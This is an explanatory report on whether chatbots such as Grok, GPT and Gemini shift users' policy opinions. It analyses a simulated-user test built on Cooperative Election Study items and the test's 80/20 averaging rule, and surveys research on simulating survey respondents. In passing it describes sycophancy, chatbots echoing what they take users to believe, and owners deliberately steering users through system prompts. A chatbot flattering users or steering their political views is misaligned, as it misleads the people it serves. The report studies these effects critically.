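# Whether chatbots steer users' opinions on policy: tests against the Cooperative Election Study and experiments with people

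## The question, the survey and what "steering" means

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok run on large language models, programs that learn to write by training on huge amounts of text. People ask them political questions, and researchers want to know whether the answers change those people's views on public policy, and in which direction. In March 2026 John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the Financial Times, wrote that chatbots pull their users away from the political extremes, Grok towards the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek towards the centre-left.

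His article appeared on 28 March, according to the linguistics blog Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). The Ukrainian news site Hvylya reports that he took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study (CES), a large US survey of political opinion, and had each chatbot discuss them with simulated users, which are language models playing the part of people. A critical blog post, From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), quotes him as finding that every chatbot nudges people towards "more moderate and expert-aligned stances".

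For that answer to hold, chatbots must take positions that can be compared with the public's, and real people must move towards those positions when they chat. A good survey helps with the comparison but cannot show whether anyone moves. Simulated users can show this only to the extent that the answers of the model playing the user change as a person's would.

### The Cooperative Election Study

The Cooperative Election Study (CES) began in 2006, when 39 universities joined to run one survey of American elections. According to the announcement of its 2025 wave, its coordinators are Brian Schaffner of Tufts University, Jeremy Pope of Brigham Young University, Stephen Ansolabehere of Harvard and Marissa Shih of the polling company YouGov, and the National Science Foundation has supported it since 2010. Research teams join by buying a module, which costs $14,000 and lets a team put its own questions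 to 1,000 people. Sixty teams took part in 2024. Everyone in the survey also answers a shared set of questions, called the Common Content, which researchers use to test chatbots.

In even years YouGov interviews people twice, once before the November election and once after it. In odd years there is a single, shorter wave. The latest election-year data available are from 2024. The Cooperative Election Study's *CES estimates on the 2024 presidential election* (2024) reports that YouGov had interviewed 78,247 adults for that year's survey by 25 October. The finished Common Content file normally holds about 60,000, because the study deliberately discards some completed interviews when it builds its sample.

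Most respondents to the Cooperative Election Study are members of YouGov's online panel, who signed up themselves rather than being telephoned at random and who earn points they can exchange for gift cards. Others come through online advertisements or from another survey company, as Schaffner and Kuriwaki explain in *Cooperative Election Study FAQs*. To make these volunteers resemble the country, YouGov draws a random sample of people from the American Community Survey, a very large survey run by the Census Bureau. The people in this sample don't take part in the study but serve as a template, and YouGov looks for the volunteer most similar to each of them. The study's *About & Methodology* defines similarity by a weighted Euclidean distance. YouGov takes the differences between two people in voter registration, age, race, gender and education, squares them, multiplies each by a weight, adds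 them up and takes the square root. If the template contains a registered 52-year-old Hispanic woman with a degree, the volunteer at the smallest distance from her takes her place.

Weighting then corrects the imbalances that remain after matching. If the matched sample still has too few young men without degrees, each of them counts for slightly more than one person. YouGov chooses the weights so that the sample agrees with the government figures on gender, age, race, Hispanic origin and education, including combinations of them. It then adjusts the weights for voter registration, vote choice and whether people describe themselves as born-again Christians.

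Matching works well for the traits it uses and less reliably for others. People who join a survey panel are probably more interested in politics than others of the same age and education, and matching on those two traits doesn't remove that difference. The 2024 wave shows that a large sample doesn't guarantee accuracy. Its preliminary estimate had Kamala Harris four points ahead of Donald Trump among likely voters, but Trump won the national vote by about one and a half. With a sample equivalent to 48,732 likely voters, chance alone should have moved the margin by only about a point. Late decisions and the turnout model may explain part of the error, and the final weights should correct much of it. Still, a gap of a few points between a chatbot and "the public" on a CES item deserves some caution.

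### What the policy questions look like

The principal investigators of the Cooperative Election Study write its Common Content in the summer before each election. In many of the policy items, respondents say whether they support or oppose one concrete measure. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, put 46 such items to 43 language models and compared the replies with those of 60,000 respondents. The measures included banning assault rifles, increasing spending on border security by $25 billion, and expanding Medicare, the public health insurance that mainly serves older Americans, into a single programme that covers everyone.

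Some questions offer more choices than yes or no. On state spending, for example, respondents choose among five options from "greatly increase" to "greatly decrease" for areas such as welfare and law enforcement. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, selected 84 questions on political issues from the 2022 wave, each with two, four or five possible answers. They excluded questions about facts, personal experience and respondents' political leaning.

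Much of the survey's appeal is that its questions are concrete. Many earlier tests of chatbots used political quizzes full of broad statements about freedom or authority, which a model can answer agreeably without committing to a position. That is harder to do with a question about banning assault rifles. The survey is also large. Gong and colleagues split Americans into twenty groups by race, gender and five grades of ideology, and a sample of 60,000 gives each group 3,000 people on average, compared with 50 in an ordinary poll of 1,000. The files are public and include each anonymous respondent's answers to all the items, so a researcher can take one real combination of opinions, such as those of a conservative who supports abortion rights, and build a simulated user from it.

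Because the survey data are public, a language model tested against them may have been trained on the results. The 2022 data came out in March 2023, and GPT-4o-mini, the model Gong and colleagues tested, was trained on text up to October 2023. They think it unlikely, but possible, that its training text included summaries of the results it had to predict.

The survey itself has other limits. The CES covers only the United States, and its division between left and right does not apply in other countries, so a British Conservative who is content with the National Health Service would be on the American left on the Medicare question. Items with two answers also do not measure how much a person cares. Someone who would ban assault rifles if asked, but never otherwise thinks about it, counts the same as someone who votes on that issue alone. This matters a good deal for a study of persuasion,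 because a yes-or-no item cannot detect a change from firm to wavering support.

What counts as "extreme" also depends on where the survey items put the ends of the scale. From Arse to Elbow reports, after an exchange with Burn-Murdoch on the social network Bluesky, that his source data accentuate the differences between Democratic and Republican voters, and that the far-left position was roughly Barack Obama's. The survey's design makes this plausible. According to an older home page of the Cooperative Election Study (CES), part of the questionnaire asks people to assess roll-call votes in Congress, which tend to be on issues that divide the parties. Someone who gives the liberal answer to every yes-or-no item sits at the left end of the scale, as does a revolutionary socialist, because no item offers a position further left. A chatbot that moves people from that end toward the centre may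 therefore be moving them away from the ordinary platform of a major party. The CES investigators did not choose the items to identify extremists, so the views at the ends of the scale may not be extreme.

Finally, each wave interviews new people. The study once followed the same respondents, from 2010 to 2014, but that was well before the public had chatbots. So the CES can show where Americans stand on a policy in a given autumn, but not whether any individual changed their mind, or why.

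### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the government should ban assault rifles. The developer has already trained the underlying model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a vast collection of web pages, books and other writing. A model at this stage, known as a base model, has no fixed position on guns. Given the opening of a gun-rights pamphlet, it will continue the pamphlet. But if its training text contains more arguments for a ban than against one, it may also argue for a ban more often when asked a neutral question.

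Post-training turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions. People write examples of good answers and rate the model's own attempts, though other models now do some of the rating. The developer then adjusts the model so that it gives more answers of the kinds that were rated highly. During this process, a chatbot learns to set out both sides of an issue or decline to take one. The ratings can affect its political answers even if the rating criteria have nothing to do with politics. For example, a rater who rewards answers that cite research may unintentionally favour a reply about guns based on public-health statistics over one based on the constitutional right to bear arms.

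The company that offers the chatbot then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything. An instruction to give balanced answers on contested subjects can immediately change every reply about guns, without further training. If the chatbot searches the web, the reply also depends on which pages the search returns and how the model summarises them. If it remembers past conversations, a user who once mentioned a hunting trip may get a different answer from a user who mentioned a school shooting. Most chatbots also choose their words with a little randomness, so a person who asks the same question twice can get answers with different emphases.

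"GPT's position on gun control" is therefore shorthand. Aldahoul and colleagues say of their own measurements that a model has no single ideology to discover, only a range of answers that vary with the wording of the question and the role it is asked to play. For the CES items, they told each model to pretend to be an American voter and set the randomness of its answers to the minimum. Researchers who do this usually reach the model through a programming interface, without the consumer app's search, memory or system prompt. This tests the model more cleanly but reflects less accurately what users see in the app.

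### Lean and opinion shift

A chatbot's *lean* is the political direction of what it says. An *opinion shift* is a change in a person's answer to a policy question after using the chatbot. The two are easy to confuse because a chatbot with a lean seems bound to influence somebody.

Suppose 1,000 people join a study, and a coin toss decides which of them first discuss a rise in the minimum wage with a chatbot that offers only left-leaning arguments for it. Everyone then says whether they support the rise. If support is 62 per cent both among those who chatted and among those who did not, the chatbot leans strongly to the left but has not changed opinion on average. Perhaps most people had heard the arguments before, or noticed that the chatbot was one-sided and discounted what it said. If support is 66 per cent among those who chatted and 62 per cent among the rest, and the gap is too large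 to be chance, the chatbot has shifted opinion by four percentage points. Drawing that conclusion requires the group who did not chat, because opinions also change with the news and simply from answering a survey twice.

A chatbot can also shift opinion without leaning either way. If it fairly lists the arguments on both sides, some supporters of a rise will hear for the first time that it might lead to job losses. If fewer people have already heard that argument than the arguments for a rise, a balanced conversation could lower support.

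*Steering* means a systematic shift of opinion in one direction that a chatbot causes, whether or not anybody intended it. A chatbot that moves some people left and as many right, for reasons particular to each person, is not steering in this sense. The definition does include Burn-Murdoch's claim, in which the direction depends on where a person starts. If a chatbot pulls everyone towards a point slightly left of centre, committed conservatives move left and committed radicals move right, but each group moves predictably.

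Aldahoul and colleagues argue that studies of political bias in chatbots often conflate a model's political lean with its influence on users, when the two "need not move together". In their experiment with 1,523 people, ordinary conversations with models chosen for their lean produced no detectable shift in participants' opinions, which supports this argument.

### Three ways steering could come about

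Steering is *deliberate* if someone chose its direction. For example, an owner who wants users to favour lower taxes might have the system prompt or the training examples written to encourage that view. Some chatbots are openly political. Brookings, a Washington research institute, counted two of these among the seven it tested.

Steering is *incidental* if it follows from choices that someone made for other reasons. For example, a company may train its chatbot to prefer official statistics, avoid giving offence or sound measured because customers and lawyers like these things. The resulting answers may sit closer to one party's positions than to the other's, even though the company did not choose that direction.

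And it is an *artefact of training data* if it reflects the balance of opinion in the text the model learned from. For example, *Will AI calm us all down a bit?*, in the trade magazine MediaCat, attributes chatbots' moderate tone to their heavy reliance on sources such as Wikipedia.

The categories overlap in some cases. People choose the text that goes into the collection, and they can skew it by accident, by preferring well-edited prose, or on purpose. A company may also discover an incidental lean and do nothing about it. It seems best to keep calling that lean incidental unless the company left it in place because it liked the direction, which outsiders can rarely establish.

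The direction of a model's lean is weak evidence of where the lean came from. From Arse to Elbow describes Grok's more conservative answers as consistent with its owner's preferences. They are, but they could also come from different training text or from an effort to make Grok blunter than its rivals. Comparing a base model with the same model after post-training gives better evidence. If the base model already has the lean, the training text is the likely source, whereas a lean that appears only after post-training probably comes from the company's choices. Even then, telling whether anyone chose the direction requires something like a published or leaked instruction, or a statement from the company.

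An instruction to be neutral is harder to classify. The company gives it deliberately, and it may well move users at both ends of the scale towards the middle. But if the company meant to keep the chatbot from taking sides, and not to change what users believe, the effect on their opinions is incidental.

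## The test with simulated users and what its averaging rule builds in

Burn-Murdoch's test used language models instead of people as the users. Answers from a real survey represented public opinion, and a formula set how far each conversation would move a user's opinion. These details come from descriptions by people who read his article, two of whom wrote to attack it, and none of them describes the whole method.

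### How the test worked

Hvylya is the only source for much of the procedure. Each chatbot discussed each of the 61 topics several times, which was sensible because a single conversation might produce an unusual answer. Half of the simulated users had a persona (a description of a character for the model to play) based on the beliefs of real Americans, and the other half came with no information about their politics. Burn-Murdoch matched simulated users to chatbots using YouGov figures on which chatbots Democrats and Republicans prefer.

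The averaging formula comes from a single account. James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist in Toronto, wrote in UnHerd (2026) that Burn-Murdoch averaged the simulated user's first stated opinion with the chatbot's response, giving the user's opinion a weight of 80 per cent and the chatbot's 20 per cent. Rosen-Birch thinks the test is bad science, but he has no obvious reason to misstate the formula, and his description of the users agrees with Hvylya's. If he is right about the formula, it determines some of the test's results whatever the chatbots say.

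Neither account names the model that played the users, gives the number of conversations, or explains how the rule worked for users without a persona. Those users had no stated politics and so, presumably, no opinion to start from. Perhaps Burn-Murdoch used their conversations to find out what each chatbot says to a user whose politics it doesn't know, and then averaged that with real survey answers, but this is a guess.

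From Arse to Elbow quotes a passage that breaks down the results by chatbot. Grok moved most people to the right, but it moved conservative hardliners back towards the centre. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek shifted opinions by similar amounts, moving most people slightly left and those on the left fringe to the right. Hvylya adds that hardliners on both sides still moved towards the centre, on average, when the chatbots had information about their politics.

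Burn-Murdoch also looked at conspiracy claims, including that elections are rigged and that vaccines cause autism. He found that people who post on social media hold such beliefs more often than the public does, whereas chatbots almost never express agreement with them. This result doesn't depend on the 80/20 rule, because it concerns what chatbots say, not what their users come to think. For the same reason, it can't show that chatbots reduce belief in conspiracies or that social media increases it. People who already believe that an election was rigged may post more.

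### What the rule does to any set of opinions

Put opinions on a scale from −1 at the left end to 1 at the right. Call the user's position u and the chatbot's position m. After the conversation, the user's new position is

0.8u + 0.2m.

Suppose five users hold positions of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a centre-left chatbot gives them all the answer −0.2. The user at 1 moves to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.2), which is 0.76, and the user at −1 moves to −0.84. The mean goes from 0 to −0.04, and the standard deviation (SD) falls from 0.71 to 0.57, a drop of exactly 20 per cent.

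The SD would fall by the same 20 per cent for any set of users and any chatbot answer, because the rule multiplies the distance between any two users by 0.8 when everyone hears the same answer. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrinks by 20 per cent too. If the chatbot gave everyone the most left-wing answer on the scale, −1, the mean would drop to −0.2, but the SD would still fall by 20 per cent. Measured by the spread of opinion alone, a chatbot that pushes everyone towards one extreme would therefore appear to reduce polarisation as much as a moderate one.

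The picture changes if the chatbot's answer depends on who is asking. A simple way to write this is

m = a + bu + noise.

Here a is what the chatbot says to someone in the centre, b measures how far its answer follows the user, and the noise is random variation between conversations. A chatbot with b = 0 says the same to everyone. With b = 1, its answer moves one step to the right for each step the user is to the right. Under the 80/20 rule, the user's new position is (0.8 + 0.2b)u + 0.2a, plus a fifth of the noise. Without the noise, the rule multiplies the SD by 0.8 + 0.2b.

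| User's starting position | After a chatbot that says −0.2 to everyone (b = 0) | After a chatbot that follows the user halfway (a = −0.2, b = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −0.84 | −0.94 |
| −0.5 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Mean (0 at the start) | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| SD (0.71 at the start) | 0.57 | 0.64 |

So at b = 0.5 the SD falls by 10 per cent, and at b = 1 it stays the same. It grows only if b is above 1, which would require the chatbot to answer a mild conservative with a view more conservative than the user's own, and a mild liberal with a more liberal one.

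Noise in the chatbot's answers can also widen the spread, but only if there is a lot of it. With b = 0, the new variance (the square of the SD) is 0.64 times the public's variance plus 0.04 times the variance of the chatbot's answers. The variance therefore grows only if the chatbot's answers have more than nine times the variance of the public's opinions, or more than three times the SD. No set of answers on a scale from −1 to 1 can have an SD above 1, so this cannot happen if the public's SD is 0.71, as in the example. Even a chatbot that tossed a coin to choose between the most left-wing and the most right-wing answer would reduce the SD of a large population like this one by about 15 per cent.

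The rule also explains why opinion in Burn-Murdoch's charts looked much the same after the chatbots' nudge. The charts apparently showed a public clustered towards the ends of the scale, and the blog From Arse to Elbow asked why there was no bell curve with most people in the middle. It suggested that the chatbots were too eager to please. That may play a part, but the rule would produce this picture anyway. Taking 80 per cent of everyone's position and adding a constant squeezes a distribution without changing its shape, so the two humps remain, slightly closer together.

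A similar calculation weakens the contrast with social media. Suppose people who scroll through posts also move a fifth of the way towards what they read, and everyone reads the same mix of posts. Their opinions would then converge by 20 per cent, however angry the posts were, because everyone would move towards the average post's position on the scale. Under this rule, social media polarises people only if their feeds show them content more extreme than their own views (b above 1), which may be true. But Rosen-Birch reports that Burn-Murdoch took his case against social media from an earlier column of his own, so the simulated conversations did not test the two media against each other.

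The rule also can't describe repeated use, so at best it applies to the hours after one conversation. After ten conversations with the chatbot at −0.2, the five users would have lost 89 per cent of their spread, and the committed conservative who began at 1 would be slightly left of centre. People don't behave like this, since regular newspaper readers don't all end up agreeing with their paper.

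### The results that could have come out differently

The averaging rule guaranteed that users' opinions would converge, as long as the chatbots neither exaggerated their users' views nor answered wildly at random. It also guaranteed that users at the very end of the scale would move inward unless a chatbot agreed with them completely, because they could not move further out. The two results that could have come out differently were each chatbot's position on the scale and how closely its answers follow the views of a user whose politics it can detect.

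Each chatbot's position, a in the formula, was measured. Grok could have landed on the left with the others, and DeepSeek could have differed from the American models. The rule divides each position by five and counts the result as a change in the user. Rosen-Birch objects to calling Grok centre-right, given that it once called itself "MechaHitler". Grok can be centre-right on average and still have such outbursts, because an average over ordinary policy questions would hardly register them. For someone worried about the outbursts, the relevant measure is how extreme a chatbot's worst answers are, which the average leaves out.

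The second result answers Rosen-Birch's complaint that Burn-Murdoch was "completely ignoring" sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with what they take the user to believe. Half of the simulated users had political personas, and by Hvylya's account hardliners among them still moved toward the center. Chatbots that echoed their users perfectly would have left those hardliners where they were, so b was below 1.

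None of the published accounts gives a figure for b. If a chatbot says −0.2 to a centrist, a user at −1 moves inward whenever b is below 0.8, because the chatbot's reply is then to the right of −1. If b were 0.75, the chatbot's replies would largely track its users' positions, yet hardliners on both sides would still move slightly inward, and the SD would fall by 5 per cent instead of 20. The statement "Moderation held when the chatbot had information about the user" is therefore compatible with either a strong effect or a very weak one.

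Other studies don't settle the value of b. In an audit with 160 people before the 2026 midterm elections, the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) found that turning on ChatGPT's memory shifted the partisan slant of its answers only 0.10 SD towards the user's side. *AI Pandering* used models to simulate partisan users and found that chatbots converged towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations, but this percentage doesn't measure how far they moved.

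The YouGov figures on who uses which chatbot also matter, because if conservatives prefer a right-leaning chatbot and liberals a left-leaning one, people on the right hear answers further to the right even if neither chatbot adapts to its users. Across the population, this has the same effect as a higher b. Suppose the two users on the left of the example talk to a chatbot at −0.2, the two on the right talk to one at 0.2, and the centrist divides their time equally between them. The SD then falls by 15 per cent instead of 20. To cancel the fall altogether, the two chatbots would have to be at about −0.82 and 0.82. The chatbots that Burn-Murdoch describes as centre-left and centre-right are presumably much closer together. But if people came to choose chatbots as they now choose cable news channels, the average effect could become very small even if no chatbot's behaviour changed.

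### Where the 20 per cent comes from

Rosen-Birch objects mainly to the weight itself. Burn-Murdoch justified it by citing *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study in the journal Science in which British adults discussed political issues with language models that had been instructed to persuade. Rosen-Birch sees no reason why an ordinary chatbot asked to explain the minimum wage should have the same effect.

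*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* also used different units. It measured agreement with political statements in percentage points, and compared the average among people who had a persuasive conversation with the average in a control group that had none. The weight is a share of the distance between the user and the chatbot, so it can't be calculated from the difference in averages without knowing that distance. A shift of ten points corresponds to a weight of 20 per cent if the chatbot argued for a position 50 points away, but to 10 per cent if the position was 100 points away.

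A rough comparison suggests that 20 per cent is too high for ordinary use. In the example, the committed conservative moves from 1 to 0.76, which is 12 points on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 100. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, conversations with GPT-4o that were meant to persuade moved people by about ten points on average. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because a committed opponent has further to move than the average participant. Still, it would be surprising if a chatbot that only stated its view moved a committed opponent more than a chatbot meant to persuade moved the average person.

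The best reply is that the direction of the result does not depend on the weight. If w is the weight on the chatbot's position, the rule multiplies the SD by 1 − w(1 − b), again leaving noise aside. With b = 0 and a weight of 2 per cent, the SD falls by 2 per cent, users still move towards the chatbot, and hardliners still move inward. The argument about the 20 per cent therefore bears mostly on whether the push is large enough to matter.

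This reply works only if the weight is above zero and roughly the same for everyone, and we can't safely assume either. Aldahoul and colleagues found no detectable shift after ordinary conversations with models chosen for their lean, so the weight for a default chatbot might be too small to notice. People may also differ in how much they listen. If the users at −1 and 1 ignore the chatbot and only the three in between move, the SD falls by less than 4 per cent. The SD can also rise. Suppose only the two left-wing users trust a chatbot whose position is −1. The user at −0.5 moves to −0.6, nobody else moves, and the SD goes up by about 2 per cent. Opinions could therefore move further apart if people mainly trust chatbots that share their politics, even when each chatbot gives every user the same answers.

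Researchers could estimate the weight directly by asking people for their opinion before and after a conversation with a default chatbot, then fitting a line that predicts the second answer from the first. If the chatbot says the same to everyone, the 80/20 rule implies a slope of 0.8, so two people who began ten points apart should end eight points apart. The test needs a control group because careless answering can also make extreme opinions look milder the second time. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) fitted this kind of line in an experiment with spoken conversations. Among people who had no conversation with a model, the slope was 1.02, with a standard error of 0.03, so their opinions had hardly moved. A slope of 0.8 among people who had used a default chatbot would be easy to distinguish from this.

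The rule also treats the chatbot's position as a single number, fixed for the whole conversation. In real exchanges, users influence the chatbot too. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), where people debated with a language model over several turns, participants who made emotional appeals got it to change its response 40 per cent of the time. If a user changes the chatbot's position halfway through, it is unclear which value of m should go into the average.

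### Whether a model can stand in for the user

Rosen-Birch's other major objection is that the simulated users are models, not people. He writes that when one model argues with another and the second changes its answer, it is an open question whether anything like a belief has changed, especially since models tend to be agreeable.

The research gives him good reason to worry. The closest test is in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026), which used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The researchers paired each of 3,016 replies that had earned a delta with a reply to the same post that had not. They then told eight language models to play the person who wrote the post and judge whether each reply had changed their view.

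The models did little better than guessing. They were wrong between 41 and 46 per cent of the time, while a coin toss would be wrong 50 per cent of the time because exactly half of the replies had succeeded. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models also made different mistakes. In 38 per cent of its judgments, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted an argument that had left the real person unmoved, while GLM-4.7 rejected an argument that had worked in 31 per cent of cases. A researcher who measured persuasion by asking simulated users whether they had changed their minds could therefore get a large or a small effect depending on which model played the users.

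The real posters were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in something new, whereas the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. Agreement between models and people was no better for policy questions than for questions of fact or value. People who post on ChangeMyView have asked for counterarguments, so they are not typical voters, but that doesn't improve the models' performance.

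But if Rosen-Birch's own description of the method is correct, this evidence doesn't apply to Burn-Murdoch's test, because the simulated users never had to decide whether they had been persuaded. They gave an opinion at the start and took part in a conversation, and the 80/20 rule then determined how much that opinion changed. Given what Chen and colleagues found, a fixed formula is arguably the more honest choice, since everyone can see the assumption and replace the number. The simulated users could still distort the result, but only through their starting opinions and what they got the chatbots to say.

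Simulation has its best record in reproducing people's starting opinions. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) describes a study led by Lisa Argyle in which GPT-3, given basic facts about a person's background, reproduced many of the links between attitudes that researchers find in people with that background. Based on results like these, firms now sell "synthetic respondents" to businesses and political campaigns.

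*Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling* (2023) reports an early test against the CES. Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier asked GPT-3.5 to write a letter to the editor in the voice of, for example, a politically moderate, non-white woman aged between 45 and 60, and to put a score for her position at the top. They collected 56,000 answers on seven questions from the 2022 survey, for about $18. When they grouped the answers by ideology, the correlation with real respondents was 98 per cent on a total ban on abortion and 97 per cent on approval of the Supreme Court.

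The errors matter more for Burn-Murdoch's purpose. The model exaggerated partisan differences. On importing prescription drugs and on background checks for young gun buyers, real opinion changed gradually across the range from liberal to conservative, but the model's answers put liberals on one side and conservatives on the other. The simulated answers also failed to show that older people feel safer around the police, and they made women far more opposed to an abortion ban than men, when the real difference was small. On the war in Ukraine, which began after the model's training data ended, it predicted that very liberal Americans would oppose US involvement, but most of them supported it, like nearly everyone else in the survey.

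If the model exaggerates a user's starting opinion, the error affects the shift calculated by the 80/20 rule. Suppose a conservative's real opinion is 0.4, but the model plays them at 0.8. With a chatbot at −0.2, the rule moves the real opinion by 0.12 and the simulated one by 0.2. The test would then overstate both how far apart people were at the start and how much the chatbot brought them together.

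GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but it isn't clear that newer models have stopped exaggerating partisans' views. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) had bots play a typical Democrat and a typical Republican and compared the bots' environmental attitudes with those of 500 real partisans. Both bots were more extreme than the people they represented.

Simulated respondents also vary too little within a group. Bisbee and colleagues, in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), had ChatGPT report feelings towards parties and social groups in the voices of different Americans. *Polypersona* (2025) summarises their results as showing less variation than real data and different estimates of how traits relate to each other. Sanders and colleagues cite an earlier version of Bisbee and colleagues' paper for its warning that the same test can give different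 results months apart, because OpenAI may have changed the model in between. With both kinds of error, the simulated public consists of tight clusters, one for each type of partisan, that are too far apart. The overall SD might be about right by accident, even though few of the simulated people resemble anyone real.

Users without a persona have a different problem, because a model with no instructions about its politics still has political leanings. Key reports that Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback were closer to the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans than the same models were before that training. If a model like this supplied the starting opinions for half of Burn-Murdoch's users, many of those users would have started close to the positions of GPT and Gemini and had little distance to move. Using real survey answers as the starting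 opinions would remove this problem.

Burn-Murdoch's best defence is that the other half of his users had personas built from the beliefs of real respondents, which is much better than a label such as "moderate woman, 45 to 60". *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee and Perelli, 2026) compared several sources for personas. Those built from unrelated material rarely did better than demographic facts alone. Those built from people's answers to the survey in question carried over better to new questions as more of those answers became available. A CES respondent has answered dozens of policy items, so the model has many answers to draw on. On any topic the respondent has already answered, a researcher can take the starting opinion, u, from the data file and use the model only to hold the conversation. Hvylya's description fits this reading but doesn't confirm it.

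*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) proposes a new way to build personas, but still reports gaps between its simulated answers and human data. It warns against using simulated answers in place of a real survey, particularly for groups that appear little in the training data. Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton, whom Key interviewed, favours combining simulated answers with real ones. For this test, that would mean having a few hundred people discuss some of the same topics with the same chatbots and checking whether the simulated conversations went the same way.

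Simulated users might not behave like real people. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took about 1,000 real conversations in which people used a chatbot for a task, then had models play the user and attempt the same tasks. Real people typed 150 words per conversation on average, while GPT-5.2, playing a character suited to the task, produced 2,102. Most of the simulated users were wordier than real ones, and they tended to reveal more about themselves, give more positive feedback and cause fewer misunderstandings.

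These differences affect a test of political influence in two opposite ways. A simulated conservative who announces their job, church and voting record gives the chatbot more to adapt to than a real one who types a single line. If b stayed below 1 even then, it is probably lower in ordinary use, which supports Burn-Murdoch's case. But a real hardliner who dislikes the first answer may argue, rephrase the question until they get a reply they like better, or close the window. A simulated user does none of this, and the chatbot's position then counts for 20 per cent of their new opinion, as if they had listened to the end.

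The choice of model to play the user can also change the outcome. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on customer service tasks for a shop, and an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. There is no reason to expect the same figure for political conversations, but Burn-Murdoch could have tested for an effect fairly cheaply by running his conversations again with a different model as the user. There is no mention of this in the published accounts. If Grok still came out to the right of the others by a similar margin, we could be much more confident in the most informative part of his result.

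### What the ends of the scale stand for

From Arse to Elbow complains that the left end of the scale is roughly Barack Obama's position, and better simulated users would not fix this. The 80/20 rule makes the problem worse because it moves people at the ends of the scale further than people near the middle, and questions that separate the parties well put many ordinary partisans at or near −1 and 1. A mainstream Democrat who agrees with the party on every item moves from −1 to −0.84, which the test counts as a move away from extremism.

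The blogger also describes the public in Burn-Murdoch's charts as mostly left of centre, with the largest group at the far left. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudge most people slightly to the left, since under the rule anyone to the left of the chatbot moves right. Both can be true only if a good many people sit between the chatbots' position and the centre. The blogger may have misread the charts, or the zero on the scale may not be where a political scientist would put the centre. The rule establishes movement towards the chatbot. Whether that is also movement towards moderation depends on where the scale puts the chatbot and the public, and a different choice of questions could change the answer even if the conversations stayed the same.

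## How a chatbot's answers are placed on a left-right scale

Burn-Murdoch's test placed Grok centre-right. In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to Grok and five other models. Schaul (2026) reported in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that Grok gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones. A month earlier the start-up Forum AI had asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left.

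All three results could be correct. Burn-Murdoch compared chatbots with answers to a survey, the Post looked at which side's arguments appeared in very short replies, and Forum AI looked for bias in answers about current events. They may also have tested different versions of Grok.

### One question, four scores

For example, on the CES item about expanding Medicare into a single public programme for all Americans, support counts as −1 and opposition as 1. A chatbot that must answer in one word might produce "support" with a probability of 60 per cent and "oppose" with a probability of 40 per cent.

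Aldahoul and colleagues asked for one-word answers and set the randomness to the minimum, so that a model nearly always gives its more probable answer. If "support" scores −1 and "oppose" scores 1, a chatbot with a 60 per cent probability of "support" would score −1, the same as a chatbot with a 99 per cent probability. A researcher who uses the probabilities to calculate an average score instead gets 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2.

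A chatbot might write a paragraph explaining that the programme would cover uninsured people and raise taxes, and adding that the case for it is slightly stronger than the case against. The Post's reporter recorded whether a reply contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. This paragraph contains both, so it would score 0. A scorer who asked which side it favours would place it left of 0.

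| How the researcher gets and scores the answer | Score on the Medicare item |
| --- | --- |
| One word, with randomness at the minimum | −1 |
| Probabilities of the two words | −0.2 |
| A paragraph, scored by which sides' arguments appear | 0 |
| The same paragraph, scored by which side it favours | Somewhat below 0 |

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, an early comparison of models with a survey, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center to nine models. They compared the probabilities the models gave to each answer with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it. Their measure of similarity takes the order of the answers into account. Suppose a question has four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group picks the first. A model that always picks the second is one step away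 out of a possible three, so its similarity to the group is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that always picks the fourth scores 0.

This measure shows how close a model's answers are to a group's, but not whether the model leans left or right, so Santurkar and colleagues inferred the lean from which group was nearest. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had a similarity score of 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with people who call themselves very conservative. The gap is small, perhaps because many of the questions, such as those on personal relationships, have little to do with party. The model also put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single answer to most questions, including one on approval of Joe Biden. It would look like an excellent match for Democrats if compared only with their most common answer, but it matched the full range of their answers much less well because real Democrats disagree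 with each other.

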